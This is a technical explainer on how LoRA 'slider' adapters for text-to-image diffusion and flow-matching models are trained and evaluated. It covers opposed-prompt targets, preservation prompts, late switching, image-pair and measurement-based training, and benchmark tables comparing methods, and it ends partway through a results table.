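# LoRA sliders in text-to-image models: how they are trained, how well they isolate an attribute, and when they can be used to measure

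## Image generators, low-rank adapters and directions of change

A slider is a small trained add-on to an image generator that strengthens or weakens one attribute, such as a person's age or the brightness of a room, as a user raises or lowers a single number. It is usually a LoRA (low-rank adapter), a compact set of extra weights attached to a generator, called the base model, whose own weights stay frozen. Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Sliders*, trained such adapters for artists, who could prompt a model for an old man but had no precise way to request a slightly older one. *FreeSliders* (2025) uses "slider" more widely, for any method that gives explicit control over a chosen concept, trained or not.

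Researchers have also begun to use sliders to measure how another model responds to pictures that differ along a known attribute. In *Probing Perceptual Priors of MLLMs via Gibbs Sampling with Interpretable Generative Controls*, Cherep, Maes and Singh (2026) used ten sliders to control face images and asked multimodal language models (models that take in pictures as well as text) which of two faces looked more trustworthy, more intelligent or more criminal.

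The simplest experiment of this sort needs only one slider. A researcher generates images from the prompt "a portrait of a person" at five evenly spaced values of an age slider. *CompSlider* (Zhu, Duarte and colleagues, 2025) also sampled five values per slider, for age and four emotions, over 300 prompts. Suppose the faces in the five portraits range in age from about 20 to about 80. The researcher scores each portrait with a classifier, a model that rates pictures for a label such as "trustworthy", and the score falls from the first portrait to the last.

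The older portraits may also have glasses, a fainter smile or a darker background, and any of these could have lowered the score. Age is the target attribute, and any other change that comes with it is off-target. Off-target change happens often enough that people who work with sliders plan for it. Gandikota and colleagues noticed that an age slider trained on a single pair of prompts could also alter a person's race or gender. Zhu and colleagues found that the same smile slider value gave smiles of different strength at different ages. *VIBE* (2026), which describes an image editor that follows written instructions, used slider images as training pairs. Gender had to stay the same in every pair, and sliders for other attributes could change age by at most three years.

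Even if the slider changes only age, the classifier's response can be hard to interpret. The grey hair and wrinkles are one generator's rendering of old age, produced from one starting point, and the score might track skin texture that real photographs of old people lack. The slider's steps might also be uneven. If the step from the second portrait to the third covers five years and the next covers thirty, a sudden drop in the score would mostly reflect that spacing rather than the classifier's behavior. Whether only age changes and what the classifier's response shows both depend on what the slider's number does inside the generator.

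### From noise to a picture

A diffusion model learns to make pictures by learning to remove noise from them. The recipe in Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, is short. Take a training picture x₀, draw a grid ε of random numbers from a normal distribution, pick a timestep t between 1 and 1,000, and mix:

xₜ = √ᾱₜ · x₀ + √(1 − ᾱₜ) · ε

The schedule ᾱₜ is fixed and falls from almost 1 to almost 0 as t rises. With the schedule that Ho and colleagues chose, the picture has a weight of about 0.28 in the mixture at the halfway point and less than 0.01 at the end, when the mixture is almost pure noise. The network takes the mixture xₜ and the timestep t and outputs ε̂, an estimate of the noise. Training minimizes the squared error ‖ε − ε̂‖². Noise prediction is equivalent to predicting the picture, because xₜ and the noise together determine x₀ through the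 equation above.

Generation runs the other way. It starts from pure noise at t = 1,000 and repeats one update until t reaches 0:

xₜ₋₁ = (xₜ − (βₜ / √(1 − ᾱₜ)) · ε̂) / √αₜ + σₜ · z

Here βₜ is the small amount of noise that the schedule adds at step t, αₜ is 1 − βₜ, z is fresh random noise and σₜ sets its size. Each step subtracts a little of the predicted noise, rescales the result and adds a smaller amount of new noise, except at the last step, which adds none. Jumping straight to the final image would work poorly, because a prediction made from near-pure noise is an average over all the images that could still result. Broad layout settles in the early steps and fine detail in the late ones.

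The network takes a text prompt as an extra input, so its noise prediction depends on the prompt at every step. In *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021), a text encoder turns the prompt into a list of vectors. Cross-attention layers then let each location in the image draw on those vectors, weighted by how well they match what is already there.

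Rombach and colleagues also moved diffusion from pixels to a compressed version of the picture, in what they call the latent space. They first trained an autoencoder, a pair of networks in which an encoder compresses a picture and a decoder restores it. With a downsampling factor of 8, a picture of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels becomes a grid of 128 by 128 positions. After diffusion, the decoder converts the finished grid back into pixels in a single pass. Stable Diffusion and its larger successor Stable Diffusion XL, on which Gandikota and colleagues ran their experiments, both work this way. A slider on one of these models therefore changes the path that diffusion takes through the latent space, and it affects pixels only through the decoder.

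All the randomness in this procedure comes from a pseudo-random number generator, and the seed is the integer that starts it. The same prompt, seed and settings give the same picture. Changing the seed would change the person and the room, so slider experiments hold it fixed. A slider sequence is the set of images made from one prompt and one seed at successive slider values, so any difference between the images comes from the slider.

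A slider that is active from the first step can change the image's composition, because it alters the first noise prediction, which alters the input to the second, and so on. To limit this, Gandikota and colleagues kept the adapter off until the base model had laid out the scene. This made the layout steadier but weakened the edit. Across 2,500 images, they got the best compromise by switching the adapter on between timesteps 850 and 750, counting down from 1,000.

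### Predicting a velocity

Many newer generators, including the FLUX model that Cherep and colleagues used, belong to a family known as flow-matching or rectified-flow models. Lipman, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Flow Matching for Generative Modeling*, trained a network to output a velocity: for any point between noise and picture, the direction and speed in which to move. Esser, Kulal and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis*, the paper behind Stable Diffusion 3, use the simplest possible path, a straight line:

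zₜ = (1 − t) · x₀ + t · ε

Here t runs from 0 (the picture) to 1 (pure noise). Lipman and colleagues count time in the opposite direction, which often confuses people comparing code. As t increases, the point moves along the line at the constant velocity v = ε − x₀, which the network must predict. Generation starts from noise at t = 1 and steps against the predicted velocity until t reaches 0.

Straight paths are attractive because a perfectly straight one would need only one step, while a curved one needs many small steps. In real models the paths still bend, because the network receives only the point zₜ and not the picture and noise that produced it. Many training lines pass near any given point, and the best the network can do is output their average velocity. That average changes from place to place, so the path bends even though every training line is straight. Using straight training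 lines also didn't automatically improve results. When Esser and colleagues ranked 61 training recipes, plain rectified flow ranked below an ordinary noise-prediction recipe, and it took the lead only after they concentrated training on the middle timesteps, where the prediction is hardest.

For sliders the two families are closer than they look. Put v = ε − x₀ into the straight-line formula and a little algebra gives

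ε = zₜ + (1 − t) · v and x₀ = zₜ − t · v

so a velocity prediction contains a noise prediction and a prediction of the clean picture. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) treats the choice among these targets as a matter of implementation and numerical stability, with no fundamental difference in the model. A slider method that compares noise predictions under two prompts can compare velocities instead.

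### Guidance

Left to itself, a model trained this way follows its prompt rather loosely. The standard remedy is classifier-free guidance, from Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*. During training they blank out the prompt at random for some fraction of the examples, so that one network learns to predict noise both with a prompt and without. At generation time they run it both ways at each step and combine the results:

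guided prediction = (1 + w) · ε̂(with prompt) − w · ε̂(without prompt)

At w = 0, this formula gives the ordinary prediction under the prompt. A larger w moves the result beyond that prediction, further from the one the model makes without a prompt. Many papers and programs instead write the formula as ε̂(without) + s · (ε̂(with) − ε̂(without)), the form given in *A Review on Generative AI For Text-To-Image and Image-To-Image Generation* (2025). The two forms agree when s = 1 + w, so a reported "guidance of 5" can mean either w = 5 or w = 4.

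Stronger guidance reduces the variety of generated images. Ho and Salimans illustrate this with three overlapping clusters of points, one for each class. As guidance increases, each cluster moves away from the others and shrinks into a smaller region. For portraits, strong guidance on "old person" should favour unmistakably old faces at the expense of the many old people who look unremarkable. An experimenter who changes the guidance setting partway through a slider sequence is therefore changing a second variable in addition to the slider.

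In the second way of writing the formula, the difference between two predictions is a direction, and the multiplier sets how far to move along it. Slider training uses the same idea, but takes the difference between predictions for opposed prompts, such as "old person" and "young person", and stores the resulting shift in an adapter.

### The adapter

Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, devised that adapter for language models, to avoid retraining and storing billions of weights for every new task. A neural network consists largely of layers that multiply an input vector by a matrix of weights. LoRA leaves the matrix alone and adds a correction to it:

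W = W₀ + αBA

W₀ is the frozen weight matrix, with d rows and k columns, so it turns an input of k numbers into an output of d numbers. B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns, where the rank r is a small number that the designer picks. Their product BA has the same shape as W₀, so the two can be added. W is the resulting matrix that the layer uses. The multiplier α is the adapter strength, which Gandikota and colleagues let the user adjust when generating an image. Zero gives the base model, a larger value gives a stronger edit, and a negative value gives an edit in the opposite direction. Hu and colleagues also use the symbol α, but for a constant that is fixed before training and divided by the rank.

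Training B and A instead of W₀ adjusts far fewer numbers because both matrices are thin. In a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, W₀ holds 1,000,000 numbers. At rank 4, B and A hold 4,000 each, so training adjusts 8,000 numbers, or 0.8 percent as many. Hu and colleagues used rank 4 on two of the matrices in each attention layer of GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters. This cut the file stored for each task from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes.

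Before training, A holds random numbers and B holds zeros. The product BA is therefore zero, so the generator behaves exactly as it would without the adapter. Training then changes both matrices.

Such an adapter is easiest to understand at rank 1, which Cherep and colleagues used. A is then a single row a, and B is a single column b. For an input x, the adapter computes the number a · x, multiplies it by α, and adds b times the result to the layer's output. The change is therefore always along the direction of b, in proportion to one feature of the input. A slider has a pair like this at each of many layers, all scaled by the same α.

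Doubling α doubles the correction to the weights at each layer, but it does not necessarily double the change in the image, because the effect passes through many further layers and denoising steps, most of which are not linear. Zarei, Nag and colleagues (2026), in *SliderEdit++*, give this as the reason equal slider steps can produce visible jumps. The number a user sees may also differ from α. Cherep and colleagues rescaled each of their sliders to run from 0 to 1, so the slider value and the adapter strength need separate names.

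Several sliders can modify one base model at once because their corrections add: W₀ + α₁B₁A₁ + α₂B₂A₂ + … Gandikota and colleagues combined up to 50. Sliders require access to the model's weights, so researchers study them on downloadable models such as Stable Diffusion and FLUX rather than on generators offered only as a service.

### Where the directions came from

Before text-to-image diffusion, researchers were already steering pictures along meaningful directions in generative adversarial networks (GANs). A GAN turns a vector of random numbers into a picture in one pass, and is trained against a second network that separates generated pictures from real ones. Around 2020, researchers found that moving the vector along certain straight lines turned a head, aged a face or widened a smile. Some found these lines using labelled faces. Others, as in the GANSpace method, took the directions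 along which the model's internal values varied most and looked at what each one did. Cherep and colleagues remark that GANSpace directions are sometimes recognisable but often mix several attributes. In StyleGAN, a face generator, researchers found single internal units that control details that are hard to describe in words. Gandikota and colleagues later copied three of them into diffusion sliders, including one for the distance between the eyes. Diffusion models have no single compact vector to move, because they form a picture over many steps, but from 2022 onward researchers found usable directions in the middle layers of the denoising network. *Concept Sliders* then put the direction in the network's weights rather than in the values it computes for each picture, and a single direction trained this way applies to any prompt.

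### Comparing two pictures

To judge a slider, researchers need numbers for how far a picture has moved and toward what. Four tools recur:

- CLIP similarity is the closeness of two vectors produced by CLIP, a model trained on captioned images, one for a picture and the other for a text or a second picture.
- LPIPS is a distance between two pictures' activations in a pretrained vision network, weighted to agree with human judgments of small image patches.
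- DreamSim is a distance fitted to people's choices of which of two whole images looks more like a third.
- DINOv2 features are vectors from an encoder trained on images without captions, and the distance between two of them serves as a measure of how much the content differs.

Gandikota and colleagues reported that their age slider raised the CLIP score against a text describing the edit by 3.93, with an LPIPS distance of 0.06 from the original picture. For Prompt-to-Prompt, an older editing method, the rise was 1.10 and the distance was 0.15. On these two measures, the slider brought the portrait closer to the description and changed the rest of it less. Zarei and colleagues use DINOv2 differently, measuring the distance between neighbouring images in a sequence to see whether the steps are even. All four tools miss some changes, and none of them outputs an age in years.

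## Training a slider from opposed text prompts

Gandikota and colleagues trained sliders by adapting an earlier method for deleting concepts from an image generator. *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues, 2023) fine-tunes Stable Diffusion to suppress nudity or a chosen artist's style, using only the name of the unwanted concept and no collected images. The method takes the difference between the original model's noise predictions for "Van Gogh" and for an empty prompt, then trains a copy of the model to shift its predictions in the opposite direction. Each deletion permanently changes the model's weights. LECO, a variant by Tingrui Zhou, stores the deletion in a LoRA instead, so a user can adjust its strength. *Concept Sliders*, which Zhou co-wrote, replaces the single unwanted concept with two opposed prompts, such as "old person" and "young person".

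### The training target

Write P(X | person) for the probability that the base model produces picture X from the prompt "person". To make the people older, Gandikota and colleagues start from the distribution they would like the model to have:

P_new(X | person) ∝ P(X | person) · [P(old person | X) / P(young person | X)]^η

Here P(old person | X) is the probability, according to the base model, that "old person" describes picture X. The exponent η sets how strongly the ratio affects the new model's output. Suppose the two probabilities are 0.6 and 0.1 for a portrait of a sixty-year-old, a ratio of 6, and 0.1 and 0.5 for a portrait of a thirty-year-old, a ratio of 0.2. If the base model produced both portraits equally often, the new model would produce the older one 30 times as often with η = 1 and 900 times as often with η = 2.

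Computing the ratio takes no separate classifier. By Bayes' rule,

P(old person | X) = P(X | old person) · P(old person) / P(X)

and the same holds for "young person". P(X) cancels in the ratio, and P(old person) / P(young person) is the same for every picture. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum. Taking the gradient ∇, the direction in which a change to X raises a quantity fastest, then removes the constant:

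∇ log P_new(X | person) = ∇ log P(X | person) + η · (∇ log P(X | old person) − ∇ log P(X | young person))

A diffusion model can already supply these gradients. Tweedie's formula, a result from statistics, links the gradient at a noisy picture xₜ to the predicted noise ε̂ in it: ∇ log P(xₜ) = −ε̂ / √(1 − ᾱₜ). Every term carries the same factor, so it drops out and leaves a combination of noise predictions:

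target = ε̂(person) + η · (ε̂(old person) − ε̂(young person))

All three predictions use the same noisy picture and timestep. The formula resembles classifier-free guidance, with "young person" in place of the empty prompt.

Using this target at every timestep is an approximation, because adding noise to the reweighted pictures does not in general give the same distribution as reweighting the noisy ones. The derivation is a good reason to try the target, but only experiments can show what a slider trained on it does. The ratio also defines "age" as whatever distinguishes the base model's pictures of an "old person" from its pictures of a "young person". If those pictures also differ in sex, clothing or lighting, the target includes those differences.

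### Fitting the adapter

Training repeats four steps:

1. Start from random noise and denoise it partway, under the prompt "person" and with the adapter attached. The result is xₜ.
2. Switch the adapter off and run the frozen base model on xₜ under "person", "old person" and "young person". Combine the predictions into the target.
3. Switch the adapter back on and predict the noise in xₜ under "person".
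4. Compute the squared error between this prediction and the target, and adjust the LoRA's two matrices to reduce it.

At the first iteration the adapter has no effect, so xₜ is what the base model would have produced alone. In later iterations xₜ comes from the partly trained slider, so training covers the kind of partly denoised images the slider will act on in use. Training uses no outside photographs or captions.

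Gandikota and colleagues' example settings for an age slider are rank 4 and a guidance value of 4, which serves as η. Their demo on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, trains for 500 iterations by default, which takes about 25 minutes. It lets the user choose which layers receive the adapter, and labels "all layers except cross attn" as the official implementation. When they changed only the cross-attention layers in their erasing experiments, Van Gogh's style disappeared mainly from pictures whose prompt named him. When they changed the other layers, it also faded from pictures in other artists' styles. An adapter outside cross-attention should therefore depend less on the exact wording of the prompt. That suits a slider trained on "person", which they also tested on prompts such as "doctor" and "barista".

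Increasing either η or the adapter strength α makes the edit stronger. Changing η requires retraining, while a user can change α for each picture. Gandikota and colleagues treat increasing α as equivalent to retraining with a larger η, but this can hold only roughly because the picture does not respond linearly to α.

The paper's printed objective trains the slider in one direction only. A negative α reverses the learned correction, but whether that produces a convincing opposite depends on the attribute. In the paper's test of 15 sliders at 12 strengths, concepts with a natural antonym, such as expensive and cheap, gave roughly symmetric changes in CLIP score. Concepts that are harder to negate, such as wearing glasses, changed the score much less at negative strengths, because a face without glasses has none to remove. Some later software trains both directions explicitly. For example,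 the LECO trainer documented on Mintlify expands each slider definition into a pair of training tasks, one for positive strengths and one for negative.

### Preservation prompts

The instructions that accompany Gandikota and colleagues' code warn that a slider trained on "old person" and "young person" alone makes all old people male. Their remedy is to add words for the attributes that should stay fixed, called preservation prompts, to both sides of the contrast, and to sum over them:

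target = ε̂(person) + η · Σₚ (ε̂(old person, p) − ε̂(young person, p))

Here p runs through the preservation prompts, for example "male" and "female".

Suppose a prediction had only two numbers, instead of the tens of thousands in a real one, with the first tracking age and the second tracking how masculine the face looks. The base prediction for "person" is (0.2, 0.5), and the prediction for "old person" minus the one for "young person" is (0.5, 0.2). With η set to 1, the target is their sum, (0.7, 0.7), so training moves the slider toward faces that are both older and more masculine.

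Now suppose that the contrast is (0.5, 0.1) for men and (0.5, −0.1) for women. Their sum is (1.0, 0), which gives a target of (1.2, 0.5), so the second number keeps its base value. Naming the sex in both prompts puts masculinity in both predictions, so most of it subtracts out and 0.2 shrinks to 0.1. The remainder has opposite signs for men and women, so it cancels when the contrasts are added.

The sum also doubles the change in age, from 0.5 to 1.0. Halving η would bring the target to (0.7, 0.5). With seven preservation prompts, the sum would be about seven times as large as a single contrast, so a comparison between sliders trained with and without these prompts is fair only if their strengths are matched first.

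The remainders cancel only when they have opposite signs. If the contrast for women had also been (0.5, 0.1), the sum would have been (1.0, 0.2), and the slider would still make faces more masculine. This probably happens with glasses. If the base model tends to put glasses on both old men and old women, adding "male" and "female" to the prompts leaves glasses in the contrast. For sliders of people, the Hugging Face demo can fill in a standard list of seven words: white, black, asian, hispanic, indian, male and female. The list doesn't cover glasses, facial expression or background, any of which could affect a classifier that rates trustworthiness.

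In Gandikota and colleagues' ablation, preservation prompts reduced the share of images in which the person's race or gender changed by more than two-thirds, but did not eliminate these changes. They describe choosing what to preserve as an open problem and would prefer an automated method. For now, whoever trains an age slider has to guess beforehand which attributes the base model associates with age.

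### Switching the slider on late

Even a clean contrast can rearrange a picture if it acts from the first step. Gandikota and colleagues borrowed their remedy, a late start, from SDEdit, an editing method that partly re-noises a picture and then denoises it under a new instruction. They choose a switching point t₀ and vary the adapter strength over the run:

adapter strength at timestep t = 0 if t > t₀, and α if t ≤ t₀

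With t₀ = 800 and 50 evenly spaced denoising steps, the slider is off for the first ten steps. All the images in a slider sequence are therefore identical up to that point, and any differences between them arise in the remaining forty steps.

Gandikota and colleagues held the slider's strength fixed and moved t₀ from 0, where the slider never acts, to 1,000, where it acts from the start. As t₀ increased, so did both the CLIP change and the LPIPS distance from the original picture. Their preferred range of 750 to 850 is therefore a judgment about how much CLIP change to give up for a smaller LPIPS distance. Starting the slider late also lets the user raise α further before the picture's structure breaks down, which recovers some of the lost effect.

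A single t₀ is unlikely to suit every attribute. Wrinkles are fine detail and can appear late, whereas a cluttered room needs new objects, whose positions take shape early. Gandikota and colleagues did find larger LPIPS distances for their "cluttered room" slider than for most others. Their demo on Hugging Face offers switching points from 600 to 900, with 750 as the default. Experimenters should report t₀ alongside α, since the same α gives a different picture at each t₀.

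### Comparison with Prompt-to-Prompt

The main test in *Concept Sliders* compares the trained slider with two ways of editing by prompt. Prompt-to-Prompt generates a picture from the original prompt, then another from an edited prompt, reusing the first run's cross-attention patterns to keep the layout similar. For age, Gandikota and colleagues added "old" to "picture of person". The second method, which they devised themselves and call composition, starts with the ordinary prompt and adds guidance toward "old person" partway through generation.

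The table is based on 2,500 edited images per concept. Each cell gives the rise in CLIP score against a text describing the edit (higher is better), followed by the LPIPS distance from the original picture (lower is better).

| Concept | Prompt-to-Prompt | Composition | Trained slider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 1.10 / 0.15 | 3.14 / 0.13 | 3.93 / 0.06 |
| Hair | 3.45 / 0.15 | 5.14 / 0.15 | 5.59 / 0.10 |
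| Sky | 0.43 / 0.15 | 1.55 / 0.14 | 1.56 / 0.13 |
| Rust | 7.67 / 0.25 | 6.67 / 0.18 | 7.60 / 0.09 |

The slider has the lowest LPIPS distance from the original picture in every row. It also has the largest CLIP rise in every row except rust, where Prompt-to-Prompt is marginally ahead but has nearly three times the slider's LPIPS distance. The paper's text nevertheless describes the slider's CLIP scores as consistently higher.

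Composition is the more informative comparison because it also needs no training and starts late. On sky it nearly matches the slider on both measures. On age it achieves most of the slider's gain in CLIP score but changes the picture twice as much as the slider does. This suggests that much of the edit's strength comes from the prompts, and that the trained slider's larger advantage is in preserving the rest of the picture. We can't tell from this test which component is responsible, because composition lacks the opposed prompt, the preservation prompts and the adapter.

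These figures are for one positive strength per slider, and a higher strength would probably have raised both numbers. They date from 2023 and are for Stable Diffusion XL. *Text Slider* (Chiu, Fang and Chen, 2025) tested the same kind of age slider on the same base model with 1,000 images, and reported a CLIP rise of 2.01 instead of 3.93 and an LPIPS distance of 0.052. Prompts and slider strength both affect the CLIP rise, so comparisons within one paper are safer than comparisons between papers.

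### Computing the contrast during generation

The training target is a sum of predictions that the base model can make at any time, so a generator could use it directly without an adapter, as *FreeSliders* does. *FreeSliders* uses only the base prompt for the first steps. At each later step, it runs the frozen model on the base, positive and negative prompts and uses the combined prediction for the next denoising update. The user's slider value multiplies the difference between the positive and negative predictions, as η does in training. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, this difference is added after step 15 of 50. All images in a slider sequence share the first 15 steps, so the program computes them only once.

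This saves about 22 minutes of training per attribute but lengthens each generation from 6.5 to 9.5 seconds. At those rates, training a slider takes less time overall if it will be used for more than about 440 images. An artist trying out ideas will rarely make that many with one slider, but a measurement study easily could.

Without training, each preservation prompt would add two predictions to every generation step, so the seven standard words would raise the number of predictions for the contrast from two to fourteen. A trained slider needs the extra predictions only during training, and it generates at its usual speed however many preservation prompts were used. The benchmark prompts in *FreeSliders* contain no preservation words. For example, its age contrast sets "very old, aged, wrinkly" against "detailed facial features, clear skin".

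That benchmark covers ten image concepts, with 100 slider sequences for each. The training-free method had a slightly wider range than the trained slider, 2.85 against 2.54 on a CLIP-based measure, but the reported spread around each figure is about 0.8. The methods differed more clearly in LPIPS distance from the unedited image, which was 0.018 for the training-free method and 0.062 for the trained slider. Part of this gap may come from timing. The training-free method switched at step 15 of 50, a timestep of about 700, while the trained sliders came on at 800 and so had longer to alter the picture. The benchmark therefore doesn't show that the training-free method inherently changes the image less.

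The approach is easier to apply to new generators than an adapter because it changes only the sampling procedure. *FreeSliders* also applies it to video and audio models, and *FlowSlider* (2026) derives a different training-free slider from how rectified-flow image editors work.

### Training only the text encoder

Another way to save effort is to train a single new text embedding for each concept and leave the rest of the model unchanged, as Sridhar (2024) did with Prompt Sliders. The user then adjusts how much that embedding contributes to each picture. In the *FreeSliders* benchmark, these sliders barely moved the concept, with a range of 0.08 compared with 2.54 for the LoRA slider.

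Chiu and colleagues attach a LoRA to the text encoder itself. Their target has the same form as before, with text vectors τ in place of noise predictions:

target = τ(person) + Σₚ (τ(old person, p) − τ(young person, p))

They train the adapted encoder to output this target without running the diffusion model. Training one slider takes about 9 minutes and 5.7 gigabytes of memory, compared with 54 minutes and 9.6 gigabytes for a slider trained through Stable Diffusion XL. When they trained the same text-encoder LoRA through the diffusion model, training took four times as long and used more than twice the memory. The resulting slider raised the CLIP score less and had a slightly smaller LPIPS distance.

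The same text slider also works on any generator that shares the encoder. Chiu and colleagues moved theirs from Stable Diffusion XL to Stable Diffusion 1.5 without retraining, reusing the part for the one encoder that both models have. Their results are again CLIP rise and LPIPS distance at one positive strength, from 1,000 images per attribute:

| Base model | Attribute | LoRA in the diffusion network | LoRA in the text encoder |
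|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion XL | Age | 2.01 / 0.052 | 2.90 / 0.072 |
| | Smile | 0.90 / 0.021 | 3.83 / 0.035 |
| | Curly hair | 0.32 / 0.022 | 1.29 / 0.022 |
| | Chubby | 0.39 / 0.022 | 1.29 / 0.029 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Age | 2.02 / 0.080 | 1.29 / 0.066 |
| | Smile | 2.44 / 0.069 | 5.23 / 0.053 |
| | Curly hair | 2.13 / 0.114 | 0.16 / 0.044 |
| | Chubby | 0.46 / 0.051 | 0.63 / 0.051 |

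On Stable Diffusion XL, the text-encoder slider raises the CLIP score more than the diffusion-network slider does for all four attributes, but it usually changes the picture somewhat more too. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, the results are mixed, and the curly-hair slider hardly works. In ratings by 59 people, the text-encoder slider scored higher on every criterion for Stable Diffusion XL, but for Stable Diffusion 1.5 it scored lower than the diffusion-network slider at preserving the rest of the picture (3.54 against 3.98 out of 5).

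Chiu and colleagues also tried adding the difference between the text vectors directly, without training. This worked, but the effect was weaker than the LoRA's at the same settings. With the trained LoRA, very large strengths distort the picture, and the usable range depends on the rank. For age, it ran from 0 to 0.4 at rank 4 but only from 0 to 0.1 at rank 16, so a strength of 0.1 is a mild edit on the first slider and the upper limit on the second.

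For measurement, the main weakness of training in the text encoder is that the objective does not involve images. Preservation prompts can remove maleness from the difference between two text vectors, but if the diffusion network responds to the remaining "old" component by producing more men, the training error does not reflect this. Gandikota and colleagues' method computes the contrast from predictions on a partly denoised image, so at least some of these associations appear in the target, where preservation prompts can act on them.

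All three methods depend on the base model producing different pictures for the two prompts. In *Measured Sliders*, Chen, Wei and Yin (2026) tested them on changing the direction of light, using 553 prompts on Stable Diffusion XL. The light moved steadily in the requested direction in only 34 percent of slider sequences with the 2023 method, 26 percent with *FreeSliders* and 21 percent with the text-encoder slider. With the newer FLUX.1-dev as the base model, *FreeSliders* reached 98 percent.

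## Training a slider from images or measurements, and on flow-matching models

Some attributes are hard to define with a pair of opposed prompts. For example, an artist may find a particular eyebrow shape easier to draw than to describe. For such attributes, Gandikota and colleagues trained sliders on pairs of images that show a subject before and after the desired change. Later methods compute the attribute from an image's pixels with a formula, or use an image editor's output as the training target.

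### Learning from pairs of images

Call the image before the change A and the image after it B. Training adds the same noise ε to both and runs the generator on each with an empty prompt. The adapter has a negative strength for A and an equal positive strength for B, and in both cases the network must predict the noise:

loss = ‖ε̂₋(Aₜ) − ε‖² + ‖ε̂₊(Bₜ) − ε‖²

Here Aₜ and Bₜ are the noisy images, and ε̂₋ and ε̂₊ are the predictions at negative and positive strength. Each half of the loss is the ordinary diffusion training loss. Trained on the B half alone, the adapter would learn everything in the "after" pictures. The A half prevents this because changing the sign of the strength reverses the adapter's correction.

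Suppose that the correction is −D at the negative strength and +D at the positive one, and that the base model's prediction needs a correction of e_A for the first picture and e_B for the second. The loss is then smallest at

D = (e_B − e_A) / 2

For example, a pair might show the same blonde woman with small eyes and with large eyes. Suppose e_A is (0.4, −0.2) and e_B is (0.4, 0.2), where the first number tracks hair color and the second tracks eye size. D is then (0, 0.2), so the slider learns eye size and ignores the hair. A real adapter responds a little differently to each picture, so the cancellation is only approximate. Cancellation also can't remove a difference that all the pairs share. If every "after" picture had warmer light, the slider would learn that along with eye size.

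The method needs few examples. A copy of the code's instructions on Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, suggests about four to six pairs, and the project page by Gandikota and colleagues describes artists using six to eight. Text is optional, but for the eyebrow slider, the word "eyebrows" helped concentrate the edit on that part of the face.

Gandikota and colleagues tested the method on eye size, using image pairs made by the developer Jaret Burkett. They detected each face with one network, outlined the eyes with another and measured the eyes' area. They write in the text that the average area grows "2.75x", but list 1.75 in the table. The figures agree if the table lists the increase as a fraction of the original area (2.75 − 1 = 1.75), which fits its caption. An eye with 2.75 times the area is about 1.66 times as wide and as tall if its shape stays the same.

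| | Increase in eye area | New area relative to original | LPIPS distance from original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training pairs | 1.84 | 2.84 | 0.03 |
| Slider | 1.75 | 2.75 | 0.06 |
| Custom Diffusion | 0.97 | 1.97 | 0.23 |
| Textual Inversion | 0.81 | 1.81 | 0.21 |

The slider reproduces 95 percent of the increase in its training pairs. Textual Inversion, which learns a vector for a new word from example images, and Custom Diffusion, which fine-tunes the cross-attention layers, achieve about half as much and change the rest of the picture more. Custom Diffusion often added blonde hair and Textual Inversion blue eyes, because these features occurred with large eyes in the training images. Both methods were designed to teach a generator a new concept from examples, and neither uses the "before" pictures as a contrast. The experiment is good evidence for training on pairs, but it doesn't compare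 the slider with another method designed for the same task.

Image pairs that differ in only one respect are laborious to make by hand, but StyleGAN can produce many of them because a program can change one internal unit and leave the others alone. Gandikota and colleagues generated images at different settings of a unit and trained a slider on them with the pair loss. They did this for three units, which change the cheekbones (unit 77), the width of the left side of the face (unit 646), and the distance between the eyes (unit 847).

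Because the StyleGAN unit defines the change, a person can name the slider after seeing its results, or leave it unnamed. The sliders also worked on pictures unlike StyleGAN's own faces, but this is shown only through example images, with no measurement of how closely each slider follows the original unit. If a unit changes two things at once, a slider trained on its image pairs will change both.

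### Training toward a measured quantity

An example pair shows a change, but the pair loss contains no number for how much larger the eyes should become. In *Measured Sliders*, Chen and colleagues put such a number into the loss, for attributes that a program can calculate from pixels:

- lighting direction is the mean brightness of the right side of the image minus that of the left
- warmth is the mean of red minus blue
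- saturation is the gap between a pixel's strongest and weakest color channels, divided by the strongest, averaged over the image
- contrast is the standard deviation of brightness across pixels
- tint is the average of red and blue, minus green
- brightness combines mean brightness with a count of pixels above a shadow threshold.

Chen and colleagues used 60 images to fit a linear map from latents to a small color preview, because decoding latents into pixels at every training step would take a lot of compute. During training, they measure this preview, and gradients can pass from the measurement back to the adapter's weights.

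Each update picks one attribute, a sign and a random strength, and compares the measurements with the adapter on and off:

loss = Σⱼ ((ΔMⱼ − targetⱼ) / νⱼ)²

ΔMⱼ is the change in measurement j, and νⱼ puts the measurements on comparable scales. The target is the requested change for the chosen attribute and zero for all the others. Suppose the request is for 0.10 more brightness, and the adapter raises brightness by 0.08 and saturation by 0.03. With equal scales, the unwanted 0.03 of saturation adds more to the loss than the missing 0.02 of brightness. Including the zero targets reduced the largest off-target change by 53 percent on Stable Diffusion XL and 59 percent on FLUX.1-dev, at a similar edit strength.

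A preview this small can't capture every measurement accurately. Before training, Chen and colleagues compared the preview's error on each measurement with the measurement's natural range, the spread between its 5th and 95th percentiles in ordinary images from the generator. Five measurements had ranges between 2.8 and 9.1 times the error, and all five yielded orderly sliders. The range for sharpness was only 0.42 times the error. They trained a sharpness slider anyway, and sharpness tended to fall as the slider value rose. The check takes little compute and correctly separated the five measurements that worked from the one that didn't, though six is a small test.

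Chen and colleagues gave their own slider the same lighting test that the text-based sliders had mostly failed on Stable Diffusion XL, using five strengths per prompt. In the table below, effect is how far the lighting measurement moved over the slider's range, and drift is the largest movement in any other measurement. Both are measured in natural ranges, which are not comparable between the two base models. AttributeControl edits the text vectors, and the prompt ladder is an ordered series of written prompts.

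| Base model | Method | Effect | Drift | Effect ÷ drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion XL | Concept Sliders | 0.039 | 0.085 | 0.45 |
| | AttributeControl | 0.106 | 0.214 | 0.50 |
| | FreeSliders | 0.026 | 0.053 | 0.50 |
| | Text Slider | 0.020 | 0.037 | 0.54 |
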